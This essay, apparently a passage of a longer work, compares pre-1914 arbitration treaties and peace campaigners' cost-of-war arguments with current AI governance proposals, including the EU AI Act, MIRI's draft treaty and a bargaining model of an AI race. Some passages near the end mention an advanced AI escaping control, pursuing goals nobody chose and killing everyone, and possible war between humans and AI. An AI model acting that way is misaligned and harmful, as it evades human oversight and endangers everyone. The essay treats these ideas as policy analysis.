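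The tsar's original purpose came to almost nothing. The conference declared limits on military spending "extremely desirable" and went no further. The British War Office had given its delegates the argument that better weapons made wars shorter, citing seventy-seven years of war in the fourteenth century and twenty-one in the nineteenth.

Forty-four states attended the second conference, in 1907, and its formal agenda did not include reducing armaments. The conference limited the use of force to collect debts, an issue that had arisen when Britain, Germany and Italy blockaded Venezuela in 1902. The American delegation also proposed a court with permanent judges, but the proposal failed because the large and small states could not agree on how to choose them.

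### Taft tries to remove the exception

President William Howard Taft pointed out that questions of honor and vital interest were the ones likely to lead to war, so a treaty that excluded them covered only disputes that "never would involve war in their settlement anyhow". He also thought a government could call almost anything a vital interest.

The American record gave him reason to expect trouble. In 1897 the Senate had rejected a general arbitration treaty with Britain by three votes. It then insisted on approving each arbitration under the treaties of 1904 and 1905, and Theodore Roosevelt refused to ratify them on those terms because they had become agreements to agree. He later accepted the Senate's condition, and by 1909 the United States had twenty-two such treaties, including one with Austria-Hungary.

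Taft's treaties with Britain and France, signed on August 3, 1911, contained no exception for honor or vital interests. They covered every "justiciable" dispute, one that arbitrators could decide by principles of law or equity. They also dealt with a question the 1903 agreement had left open, by sending any disagreement over whether a dispute was justiciable to a commission with three members from each side. If at least five of the six members found the dispute justiciable, the countries had to arbitrate. This design was quite cautious, because a country could be made to arbitrate against its will only if at least two of its own three commissioners voted for it.

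The Senate voted 42 to 40 to remove the commission's power. It then voted 46 to 36 to exclude disputes over the admission of foreigners, the debts of American states, the territorial integrity of the United States, and the Monroe Doctrine "or other purely governmental policy". It approved the amended treaties by 76 to 3, but Taft refused to ratify them. He had hoped to try again after the 1912 election had replaced some of the senators, but he lost that election.

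Noyes thinks Taft might have succeeded if he had consulted the Senate's leaders before signing. Perhaps he would have, but they would have insisted on at least some of the exceptions. The opponents had reasons beyond party politics. They expected more complaints against the United States than by it, and they doubted foreign arbitrators would be impartial. The treaties were popular, so the problem was not that Taft had failed to persuade the public.

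Taft's treaties also had a gap, because he believed that arbitrators could not judge a nation's right to preserve itself. A government that thought its survival was at stake could have argued that the treaties did not apply.

William Jennings Bryan, the next administration's first secretary of state, negotiated more modest treaties that sent disputes of every kind to a commission, which could only investigate and make recommendations. The parties promised not to fight while it worked, usually for a year. States could accept this more easily because the recommendations did not bind them, and twenty-two of the treaties took effect. Noyes's list of them includes neither Germany nor Austria-Hungary, and Britain and France signed theirs in September 1914, when they were already at war.

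### The Hague in July 1914

Governments did propose using the Hague tribunal in the crisis that began the war. On July 23, 1914, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia forty-eight hours to accept a list of demands over the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austrian throne. Serbia had promised other governments that its reply would be "quite conciliatory on all points", according to a dispatch in the World War I Document Archive. It accepted most of the demands but refused to let Austrian officials take part in a criminal inquiry on Serbian soil. Serbia offered to submit the dispute to the tribunal or to the great powers if Austria-Hungary was not satisfied with the reply.

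Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on July 28. The following evening the tsar sent Kaiser Wilhelm II a telegram, reproduced in Historia's *The Willy Nicky Telegrams*, suggesting that they hand "the Austro-servian problem" to The Hague. The German chancellor told his ambassador in St. Petersburg that The Hague was out of the question. The tsar's proposal was not very consistent with his own actions, since Russia was already taking military measures when he sent the telegram, and he ordered general mobilization the next day.

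Part of the quarrel was well suited to an inquiry. Vienna wanted to know who in Serbia had helped the assassins, which was a question of fact, and ten years earlier a panel of admirals had answered a similar question about the North Sea shooting. One of those admirals was Austrian, and another Austrian had been the umpire in the dhows case, so the government in Vienna knew how the Hague procedures worked.

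Arbitration works by taking time and bringing in outsiders. The Muscat case, for example, had taken ten months. Austria-Hungary objected to both features. In its own account, the *Austro-Hungarian Red Book*, the government insisted on "a direct settlement" with Serbia. It had refused to extend the deadline by a few days because more time would have allowed Serbia to procrastinate and other powers to intervene on Serbia's behalf.

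A better treaty would probably not have helped. Under the 1903 wording, either Austria-Hungary or Serbia could have refused arbitration on grounds of honor, and Serbia could also have cited its independence. Taft's wording would have left Austria-Hungary free to argue that it was defending the monarchy's survival. A Bryan treaty would have required Austria-Hungary to wait for a commission, which would have meant giving up the quick punishment of Serbia that it wanted. A treaty would have made a difference only if someone had been able and willing to make Austria-Hungary wait.

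### The case for taking The Hague seriously

Many diplomatic historians have treated the Hague conferences as a sideshow. Abbenhuis (2021), in *'This is an Account of Failure'*, points out that diplomatic historians find little in them to explain why war came in 1914, while legal historians treat them as a beginning. According to a description by NIAS, a Dutch research institute, she argues in her book on the conferences that they set the tone for international politics before the war.

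Hucker (2015), in *British Peace Activism and 'New' Diplomacy*, argues that the British campaigners of 1899 were more realistic than their reputation. Most of them quickly gave up on disarmament and concentrated on arbitration, where they thought they could make progress. The journalist W. T. Stead organized a national campaign for the Hague conference, and a women's league sent the delegates a petition with more than a million signatures. Stead then ran a newspaper at The Hague that published news of the closed sessions. Hucker sees this as an early step toward diplomacy that the public could watch and influence. The American delegate Andrew Dickson White arrived expecting nothing but was "considerably encouraged" two days later.

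Stead also understood that the arbitration system could not compel governments to use it, so it depended on the public to make them do so. Within months Britain was at war with the Boers in South Africa, and British peace campaigners were facing hostile crowds.

Friedlander (1982) concludes in *Who Put out the Lamps* that law could not have prevented the war but mattered more before 1914 than most historians allow, which seems the fairest view. The revisionists are persuasive about the habits and institutions that the conferences started, and they show that the movement did not fail for lack of practical aims. But none of this is evidence that the Hague system could have restrained a great power that had decided to fight, and the system's founders had carefully avoided giving it that job.

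### Security exemptions in AI law

The two most ambitious pieces of AI law both have a national-security exemption.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization of forty-six states separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments that join must make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But they need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defense. It also excludes most research and development on systems not yet in use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights.

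AI companies may also escape the convention's obligations because each government can choose whether to apply them directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures" instead. Two members that disagree about what the convention means are to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Elihu Root would have recognized this arrangement and would probably have objected that it has no judges.

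The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a much stronger law. It binds companies directly, and fines for the worst violations can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. A minor case would be a firm in Lyon that uses AI to sort job applications. The Act classes this use as high-risk, so the system's maker will have to manage its risks, document how it works and allow for human oversight. Regulators can demand the records and impose a fine.

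Suppose a defense ministry pays a contractor to build a system that finds and attacks weaknesses in foreign computer networks. The Act does not apply to AI systems that a ministry or private company sells or uses exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so the regulators would have no authority over this one, however dangerous it was. This is a serious omission because cyberwarfare is one of the main things AI safety advocates worry about.

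The military exemption in the EU's AI Act is narrower than the exemption in the 1903 agreement, because it covers only systems used "exclusively" for military, defense or national security purposes. If a contractor later sells a military system to banks for testing their own defenses, the Act applies to that use. The most powerful AI models today are general-purpose commercial products, and their makers have duties under the Act if they offer them in Europe, even if armies also buy them. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations pose a "systemic risk", which the companies must assess and reduce. They must also report serious incidents.

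Europe also has a court that can review a government's grounds for claiming an exemption. In a 2020 case brought by the campaign group Privacy International, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by saying that it is acting for national security. The ruling may not help much with military AI, because the case was about telecommunications data and the AI Act's exemption has broader wording. Still, no judge in 1903 could have overruled Britain if it claimed that a dispute affected its honor.

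The gap would grow if governments took over more frontier AI development. A model that a government trained in secret for its own security services would fall outside both the convention and the Act. Advocates who want strict rules for commercial AI therefore have to consider where the dangerous work might move.

International efforts to govern AI also have a membership problem. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman 2025) reports a UN advisory body's finding that only seven countries, the wealthy democracies of the G7, had joined all of the most prominent efforts, while more than a hundred had joined none. China took no part in negotiating the Council of Europe's convention. Chesterman adds that most governments outside the EU have been reluctant to pass AI laws because they fear losing a competitive advantage. He considers the divide between governments and companies more important than any divide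 between countries. The prewar lawyers did not have to deal with a divide of that kind, because states owned the armies and the disputes that worried the lawyers were between states.

### A treaty without the exemption

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed a treaty that starts with the gravest danger. Its draft, published in November 2025 as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop work toward AI that far exceeds human abilities until someone knows how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and the ban would apply to their governments, militaries and companies.

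The draft would prohibit anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It would require monitoring of smaller training runs above a lower limit. People could keep using existing models. The draft would also restrict research that reduces the computation needed to train powerful AI, because otherwise developers could train more powerful models within the limit each year.

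The draft would verify compliance mainly by monitoring chips. Anyone who owns a cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared facility, where inspectors could check how it is used. Sixteen of these chips cost a few hundred thousand dollars when the draft appeared, so the rule would reach well beyond the big companies. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. Research is harder to monitor because people can develop ideas without a data center, so for research the draft relies on legal bans, interviews and whistleblower protection.

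If someone cheated, or refused to join and went ahead anyway, the members could respond first with economic pressure and, as a last resort, with force. No arbitration treaty before 1914 had anything comparable. The League to Enforce Peace, which Taft led during the war, did propose that members use force against a state that started fighting before going to court.

In *The Coalition* (2025), MIRI argues that rivals might accept such terms, comparing the agreement to a wartime alliance. Britain and the Soviet Union joined forces against Hitler despite decades of hostility, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. MIRI prefers this comparison to one with nuclear non-proliferation treaties, because those aim to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries, while its agreement would stop everyone, including the superpowers, from building advanced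 AI. It expects the coalition to last only until researchers have made the technology safe.

MIRI acknowledges an obvious difficulty with the comparison, which is that the AI threat may not seem clear, external or even possible to defeat. Churchill and Stalin both knew that the German army existed, but American and Chinese leaders would have to agree about a machine that nobody has built, while some of their advisers told them that it would bring unlimited wealth and power to whoever built it first. MIRI hopes that the danger will become clearer in time to act, which is similar to the argument for preparing plans now and waiting for a crisis.

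### Can law bind the strongest states?

Many people who accept MIRI's view of the danger still reject its remedy. They argue that powerful states keep inconvenient promises only when someone can force them to. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine assurances about its security and borders as it gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory, but Russia took Crimea twenty years later. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons program after joining the treaty that banned such weapons. Noyes similarly notes that states accused in highly political cases at the International Court of Justice have sometimes refused to appear.

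On this view, a weak treaty could be worse than none, because the more honest countries and companies would stop while the cheats carried on. AI may also be easier to hide than a nuclear program. Enriching uranium requires specialized plants, but a government might spread AI training over many ordinary computers or find methods that need far fewer chips.

These are good reasons to distrust a promise on paper, but they don't show that treaties are useless. North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and tested its first bomb 21 years later, in 2006, and 21 years is a long time in AI. The treaty was only one cause of the delay, along with a lack of money, technical problems and foreign pressure, but inspectors working under it found some of the first evidence of cheating. A large violation of an AI treaty would also be hard to conceal as long as training a frontier model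 takes enormous data centers, though that may not last.

The nuclear treaty also has a kind of vital-interests clause, which lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its "supreme interests". North Korea used this clause in 2003. The United States and China probably would not sign an AI treaty without something similar, and the US Senate would have to approve any formal treaty by the same two-thirds majority that Taft needed. But an exit with a notice period is much better than an exemption, because the rules cover a state's most dangerous activities while it remains a member, and everyone else gets a warning before it leaves.

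### Which treaties have worked

Hoffman and colleagues (2022), in *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*, collected 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Agreements on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, but those on human rights, the environment, security, humanitarian matters and the sea mostly did not. Of the design choices they examined, only enforcement mechanisms seemed able to improve the results in these other fields.

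This is bad news for the Council of Europe's convention, which concerns human rights and has no penalties. The agreement of 1903 would have done poorly too. But the studies had to compare countries that joined a treaty with those that did not, or the same countries before and after joining, and governments don't join at random. Some sign because they already intend to behave well, which makes a treaty look more effective than it is, while others sign because they have a serious problem, which makes it look less effective. We also can't tell from an average over past treaties how well an agreement to stop building something, with inspectors in the data centers, would work.

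Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compared successful and failed past attempts to restrict weapons, without a statistical analysis. They found that success depended on whether states wanted the restriction and whether it was practical. States were more willing to give up a weapon if it seemed horrible and had little military value. Restrictions were more practical if the rule was clear, compliance was visible and only a few countries had to cooperate. They concluded that a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but that states might agree on narrower limits.

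The 1899 Hague declaration on poison gas prohibited projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gases. In April 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres and let the wind carry it, and German officials argued that the declaration did not cover cylinders. A clearer, simpler rule against any use of gas would have removed that excuse, though it might not have prevented the attack.

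By these standards MIRI's proposal has some advantages. A limit on computing operations is a clear rule, and only a few countries can make the most advanced chips or afford the largest data centers. Its weakness is that states have reasons to want advanced AI, which is commercially and militarily useful and does not look horrible to most of the people who use it. Governments gave up blinding lasers in 1995, before any army depended on them, but AI is already too useful for governments to give it up in the same way.

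*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) tries to borrow what works in trade. It proposes an international body that would certify whether each country properly regulates its own AI companies. Members would refuse to import products made with AI from countries without a certificate, and would restrict the export of chips and other inputs to them. Governments would lose money by ignoring the rules, so enforcement would not require threats of air strikes. The plan might appeal to states that would never accept MIRI's terms, but it leaves out military AI.

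## The belief that proving the cost would change conduct

The peace movement's best-known writers thought they knew how to make governments want to sign treaties. They argued that a war between great powers would ruin the winners along with the losers, and that governments would give up such wars once they understood this. Carnegie was confident enough to leave his trustees instructions for what to do once war had ended.

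The writers were largely right that a great war would be ruinous. They also expected a government that knew this to stay at peace, but they said much less about why, and most of them seem to have thought the reason was obvious.

### Bloch's war of trenches

Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker who had financed Russian railroads, spent eight years on a six-volume study of future war. *Overcoming War* (Sapper, 2008) credits him with giving impetus to the first Hague conference. An English edition of the last volume came out in 1899, with a long conversation between Bloch and W. T. Stead as its preface.

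In *Is War Now Impossible?*, Bloch based his case on changes in weapons since the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. A soldier could now fire twelve times as many shots a minute, at targets a mile away, with smokeless powder that did not reveal his position. Soldiers would have to dig trenches to survive, and it would be very hard to drive them out. He estimated that 100 men in a trench could stop 336 out of 400 attackers crossing 300 yards of open ground. He expected generals to try at first to win in the old way and lose enormous numbers of men. After that, the armies would face each other in "a kind of stalemate" while their countries ran out of food and money. The war would end in bankruptcy and social collapse.

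When Bloch called a great war "impossible", he meant that it would be suicide for the states that tried it. His claim did not cover colonial wars or what he called "frontier brawls", which he knew would continue.

Much of what Bloch predicted happened. By the end of 1914 trenches ran from the North Sea to Switzerland, and by the end of 1918 the Russian, German and Austro-Hungarian empires had collapsed. But he underestimated how long governments could borrow and how much soldiers would endure, and the war he had called impossible lasted more than four years.

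Stead asked Bloch whether military men agreed that war had become impossible. Bloch said this was too much to expect, but they had admitted the facts, so "we can draw our own conclusions". At Bloch's request, the tsar had sent the book to the war ministry, where a council of experts found some mistakes but wanted every staff officer to have a copy. The officers had accepted most of what Bloch said about the cost of war and treated it as useful for fighting one.

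### Angell's argument from credit

Norman Angell, who managed the Paris edition of the *Daily Mail*, argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest no longer paid, because modern wealth consisted mostly of credit and contracts. If an invader confiscated property, credit would collapse, and so would the invader's own economy. If the invader respected property, the wealth would stay with its owners. Angell wrote that when Germany annexed Alsace, no individual German got a single mark's worth of Alsatian property. He compared conquest to London annexing the county of Hertford, which would not make Londoners richer.

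Angell also compared the prices investors paid for government bonds. Belgian bonds paying 3% stood at 96, while German bonds paying the same rate stood at 82, although Germany had one of the strongest armies in the world. If military power made a country rich and safe, investors should have preferred the German bonds.

He argued that governments armed because they feared attack, and they feared attack because everyone assumed that a successful attacker would profit. Once Europeans understood that even a successful attacker would not profit, the motive for aggression would weaken, and so would the need for defense. He therefore thought the solution to armaments and war depended on "a general realization of this truth".

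Angell's economic argument was partly wrong. Peter Liberman showed in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that Nazi Germany extracted a great deal from the industrial countries it occupied, so a sufficiently ruthless conqueror can profit. But few governments in 1914 were fighting for profit. Austria-Hungary, for example, did not attack Serbia to make money. Angell knew that people also fight for pride and ideals, and he spent the second part of his book on those motives, but the financial argument made him famous.

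### Two million copies

*New Liberalism and the Edwardian Public Sphere* (Vieira, 2012) reports that the book sold more than two million copies between 1910 and 1913 and appeared in twenty-five languages. Percy Parker, who owned *Public Opinion*, sent copies of the magazine containing a favorable review to 667 addresses in the House of Commons, 611 in the House of Lords and 487 American congressmen. He also sent reviews to 30,000 businessmen. Angell's employer, the press owner Lord Northcliffe, at first dismissed the idea, then gave him money and space in the *Daily Mail* to argue with his critics.

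The book sold much less well in the countries whose armies worried its British readers. By June 1913, it had sold 11,000 copies in Germany, 21,000 in France and 15,000 in Italy. If the total of two million is right, those three countries accounted for less than 3% of the copies.

In 1912 Sir Richard Garton set up a foundation to promote Angell's ideas. Magdalen College, Oxford, describes Garton as a Conservative who ran a family firm and was a director of two brewing companies. His partners included Arthur Balfour, a former Conservative prime minister, and Viscount Esher, a friend of the royal family who sat on the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the British government on military planning. The Garton Foundation paid for lectures and a monthly magazine, *War and Peace*, and helped organize discussion clubs. The clubs wanted opponents as members. One organizer warned a conference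 in Leeds against impatience, pedantry and stating tendencies as facts.

1914-1918-online's *Angell, Ralph Norman* (2015) explains that some British conservatives funded the peace campaign because they hoped the Germans, who were building a large fleet, would read Angell's book and be persuaded by it. Angell reassured his backers that he would not cut British defense spending "by a single sovereign" until all sides had accepted his thesis. A British reader could therefore agree with the whole book and still vote for more battleships, because the Germans had yet to be persuaded.

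Esher had heard leading businessmen testify at confidential inquiries into what a European war would do to British trade and finance, and he told an audience at Cambridge that one after another they had confirmed Angell's fears. Nicholas Lambert argues in *Planning Armageddon* (2012) that the Admiralty instead took such evidence to mean that Britain could try to wreck Germany's economy through its credit. Other historians doubt that the plan was as important as Lambert says, but it was a logical use of Angell's facts.

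Not everyone in the military was friendly. Sir Edmund Barrow published a critique, *The Fallacies of 'The Great Illusion'* (Barrow 1914), on July 1, 1914, three days after the murder of Franz Ferdinand.

In his autobiography, Angell admitted that the book's argument "failed to influence policies to any visible extent". Vieira thinks this is too harsh, because Angell wanted above all to make public debate more rational and succeeded in getting people to discuss war seriously. That is a fair defense of him as a public intellectual. But Angell also said the debate would reduce the danger of war, and there is no sign that it did.

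### Impossible or only futile?

Angell spent much of his career denying that he had called war impossible. In the preface to his 1913 edition, he described his argument as "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile". *Disillusioned by the Great Illusion* (Wyne, 2014) quotes a March 1913 letter in which Angell called war between Britain and Germany "extremely likely".

There is some evidence on the other side. Wyne also repeats a remark that Angell made in 1914, according to the writer Jacob Heilbrunn: "There will never be another war between European powers". The quotation is second-hand and contradicts what Angell had written a year earlier, though he may have said it in an optimistic moment. His biographer, Martin Ceadel, partly blames Angell's loose and alarmist writing for the confusion. The title probably added to it, since a reader who saw only the cover might well conclude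 that war itself was the illusion.

Angell was right about what his book said, but that does not make the theory behind it correct. If he thought in March 1913 that war was extremely likely, by his own estimate one of the most successful political books of the age had not yet made Europe safe.

The first Balkan War, in which Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro attacked the Ottoman Empire in October 1912, had already given Angell's critics a chance to attack his argument. Winston Churchill, then navy minister, asked who could now be "bold enough to say that force is never a remedy". The *Review of Reviews*, the magazine Stead had founded, accused Angell of lulling rich countries into false security. Angell answered in *On Recent Events in Europe* that the illusion he meant was that war brought benefits, not that it was likely. He also argued that the Turks would have kept the peace if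 they had understood that conquest was futile.

The Spectator's *Mr. Norman Angell and the Balkan War* (1913) credited Angell with the full courage of his convictions. But his answer makes his theory almost impossible to test. If people who understand the cost of war do not fight, any war shows that somebody failed to understand, and the remedy is always more explanation.

David Starr Jordan, the first president of Stanford University and a director of Ginn's World Peace Foundation, made a forecast with fewer reservations. In *What Shall We Say* (1913), he wrote that the great European war "will never come" and was, humanly speaking, impossible. He allowed that "some half-crazed archduke" or harassed minister might give the signal without quite meaning to, but he was counting on bankers to refuse to pay for a general war. When the war came, governments closed stock exchanges, stopped exchanging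 paper money for gold, and borrowed to pay for it.

### What leaders knew in 1914

Some of the men who took their countries to war had a good idea of how much damage it would do. On July 23, 1914, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, warned the Austro-Hungarian ambassador, much as Angell had warned his readers, that a war among the great powers would bring the collapse of European credit and industry. On July 29, Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, wrote to the chancellor that the coming war would destroy civilization in almost all of Europe for decades. In the same memorandum, he urged the chancellor to find out quickly whether Russia and France meant to fight, because any delay would worsen Germany's military position.

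Grey's speech to the House of Commons on August 3 shows that the argument from interdependence could even support the case for war. He told members that if Britain fought, "we shall suffer but little more" than if it stayed out. War on the continent would ruin British trade either way, so protecting trade was no longer much of a reason to stay neutral.

Leaders may not have accepted Bloch's whole picture. Many hoped for a short war, and some may have written gloomy predictions without planning for them. But it is hard to believe that another pamphlet on the cost of war would have stopped Moltke.

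### Why costly wars still happen

The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why proving the cost of war is not enough to prevent it. Suppose two states, A and B, are quarreling over something worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs A an amount a and B an amount b. On average, A gets p − a from fighting, and B gets 1 − p − b.

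They could instead divide the prize, with a share x for A and the rest for B. A does better than by fighting if x is more than p − a. B does better if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − b, which means x is less than p + b. Any share for A between p − a and p + b is therefore better than war for both. If p is 0.6 and each side's cost is 0.1, that is any share between 0.5 and 0.7.

The range between the two limits is a + b wide, so as long as war costs anything, both sides should prefer some deal to war. Angell and Bloch had shown that the costs were high, which makes the range wider. Fearon's puzzle is why states sometimes fail to agree on any point in it.

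Sometimes two sides can't reach a deal because each has private information and a reason to bluff. Suppose A and B each believe they have a 70% chance of winning, and each expects fighting to cost it 0.1 of the prize. Each will demand at least 0.6 of the prize, which adds up to 1.2, so no deal can satisfy both. An honest comparison of their armies might solve the problem, but neither wants to reveal a weakness or a secret plan.

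The commitment problem is harder, because it can cause a war even when both sides have full information. Suppose side A is growing stronger, so that its chance of winning a war is 0.4 in the first period and 0.8 in every later one. The prize is worth 1 in each of ten periods, whoever wins a war keeps it for all ten, and a war costs each side 0.15 per period.

If B fights now, it has a 60% chance of winning. It can expect 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45 per period, or 4.5 in total.

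If B waits, A can give it at most the whole prize, 1, in the first period. After that, A could get 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65 per period by fighting, so it will not accept less. B can then get at most 0.35 in each of the other nine periods, for a total of 1 + 9 × 0.35 = 4.15. B therefore does better by attacking now, although the war destroys 0.3 of the prize in every period.

Both would do better by splitting the prize equally for all ten periods. Each would then get 5, whereas an immediate war would give B 4.5 and A 2.5. But A will break this deal in the second period, when it can get 0.65 by fighting instead of 0.5 by keeping its word. B knows this, and a sincere promise from A's present leaders does not help much, because they may not be in office by then.

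Germany was in something like B's position in 1914. Russia was expanding its army and railroads, and Moltke said that spring that it would be better to fight before Russia finished. Historians disagree about how much this fear mattered compared with other motives, but to the extent that it did, arguments about the cost of war would not have addressed it.

The model supports Angell's argument more than it first appears to. If the cost of war were 0.2 per period instead of 0.15, B would get 4.0 by fighting now and up to 4.6 by waiting, so it would wait. In this example, B's decision changes at a cost of about 0.17. Persuading both governments to raise their estimates of the cost of war can therefore keep the peace, if the new estimates are high enough and the shift in power is small enough.

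Knowing how destructive a nuclear war would be probably did change how governments behaved. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that a nuclear war could not be won, and their countries never fought each other directly. But that knowledge did not stop the two countries from building tens of thousands of warheads, and AI safety advocates are trying to stop something that looks more like that arms race than like a war.

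### Applying the model to an AI race

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses Fearon's model to study a possible war between people and AI systems rather than a race between countries, but two of the dangers he describes apply to both. AI capabilities are hard to measure, and they can jump suddenly, so a balance of power that looks stable today may not last. He recommends better measurement and a cap on increases in capability.

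Suppose two governments, A and B, are racing for the advantage that comes from having the most powerful AI. B is ahead, but it expects A to overtake it because A is building power plants and chip factories faster. Both would prefer a slow, careful pace, but B can't know whether A will share the benefits or stay careful once it leads. B may decide to go as fast as it can while it is still ahead. It could also try to slow A down by refusing to sell it chips or, much worse, by sabotaging its data centers.

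The comparison fits badly in several places. In Fearon's model, a state can avoid the costs of war by making peace, but a country that stops building advanced AI would still suffer if another country's system escaped control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a race between two countries carries a 20% risk of global disaster, and that the risk is 15% if only one of them continues. A country that stopped alone would lower the risk by only 5 percentage points and give up the benefits of winning. This is Grey's argument again, and it is one reason advocates want an international agreement instead of asking one country to set an example.

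Peace was the default in June 1914, and somebody had to order an army to march before a war could start. In AI, the default is that companies keep training larger models and earning money from them, so the race will go on if leaders do nothing.

But AI negotiators might be able to make the shift in power smaller, which the model doesn't allow. The worked example takes A's growing strength as given, and B can only react to it. In AI, the shift comes mostly from the race, so an agreement to limit training or chips would reduce it. If A's chance of winning stayed at 0.4, B would have no reason to attack early. Such an agreement needs verification, so the proposals for inspecting data centers matter more than further descriptions of the disaster.

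### The same argument about AI

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a modern version of Bloch's warning in a 22-word statement. It wrote that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed.

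Those three signatures are a very direct test of the old belief. The heads of three leading AI companies said publicly that the technology might kill everyone, and their companies then released a series of more capable models. Cynics said that the statement was good advertising. The signatories could reply that they had promised to treat the risk as a priority, not to stop, and that their companies do a lot of safety research. They may also believe that a more careless company would take their place if they stopped, so the commitment problem can exist even if everyone is honest.

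AI researchers are in a similar position. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how it worded the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and most of that group presumably kept working on AI.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that an AI far more capable than people, built with anything like today's methods, would pursue goals nobody had chosen and kill everyone in the process. This would happen whichever company or country built it. Their argument resembles Angell's claim that war is useless "even when completely victorious". If the winner of a race to build such an AI would die too, nobody has a reason to race.

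This would be a very strong argument against racing if leaders believed it completely. But a leader who puts the chance of disaster at 10% still sees a 90% chance that somebody gets the prize, and may want to win it. Angell's readers could check his argument against bond prices and what had happened in Alsace, but nobody can check Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion against a past case, and experts who have studied the question for years disagree about it.

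In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. More than 100,000 people signed, among them Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed the earlier statement describing the danger, but they did not sign this call to act on it.

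### Do the warnings change minds?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of present-day harm or a benefit. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the larger concern. This is evidence against the criticism that talk of extinction distracts people from those harms. However, the effect of reading a headline may fade within a week, and the experiments measured attitudes rather than votes or donations.

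A live debate in Toronto in June 2023 was less encouraging. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued before a paying audience that AI research poses an existential threat. Most of the audience agreed with them at the start, but that share had fallen slightly by the end.

In 2022, Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers, explaining why advanced systems might be hard to control and asking for their objections. In a follow-up survey some months later, about half of those who replied said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only about 15% said it had led them to do anything new in their work. These results are self-reported and there was no comparison group, but the gap between belief and action is roughly what a reader of Bloch would expect.

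No experiment has tested how presidents respond to such warnings. Britain held the Bletchley summit five months after the 2023 statement and set up a government institute to test frontier models. President Joe Biden signed an executive order that October requiring companies to report on their most powerful models. The warnings probably helped, but ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and would have put AI on governments' agendas anyway. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had become more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI. President Donald Trump canceled the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

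So the arguments can change what people say they believe, and they have helped get some modest measures adopted. But there is little evidence that they have led any leading company or government to give up a more powerful system it wanted to build.

### Did the warnings speed up the race?

Some critics think the warnings backfired. The blogger henryaj argues in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* that people who feared advanced AI helped build it. Amodei and Paul Christiano, both early effective altruists, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model using people's judgments of its answers. They meant it as safety research, but it proved very useful for making chatbots that people wanted to use. Others from the same circle worked out how predictably language models improve with size, which made it easier to justify spending hundreds of millions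 of dollars on them.

The post also cites the journalist Karen Hao's account of Amodei's time at OpenAI. When Microsoft was about to deliver a computer with ten thousand chips, Amodei wanted to use all of them for one large language model, although many colleagues doubted it would work. He later left to found Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main rivals.

In February 2023 Altman similarly wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence, by getting people interested in it, helping DeepMind find money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have wanted to annoy a critic, but the details are plausible. An ambitious person who hears that AI could overpower humanity also learns that AI could be extremely powerful. Angell did not have this problem, because he was telling people that conquest would gain them nothing.

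The usual reply is that somebody else would have done it. Google researchers trying to improve machine translation published the design behind modern language models in 2017. Chips were getting cheaper, and any company that built a useful chatbot could make a lot of money. Christiano argued in 2023 that simpler training methods worked nearly as well as his, and that withholding his would therefore have made little difference to the pace of progress. henryaj concedes that nobody knows what would have happened otherwise.

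There is fairly good evidence that the warnings influenced who led the race, but much weaker evidence that they made it start years earlier. Losing even a year or two would matter, though, if that time would have gone into safety research.

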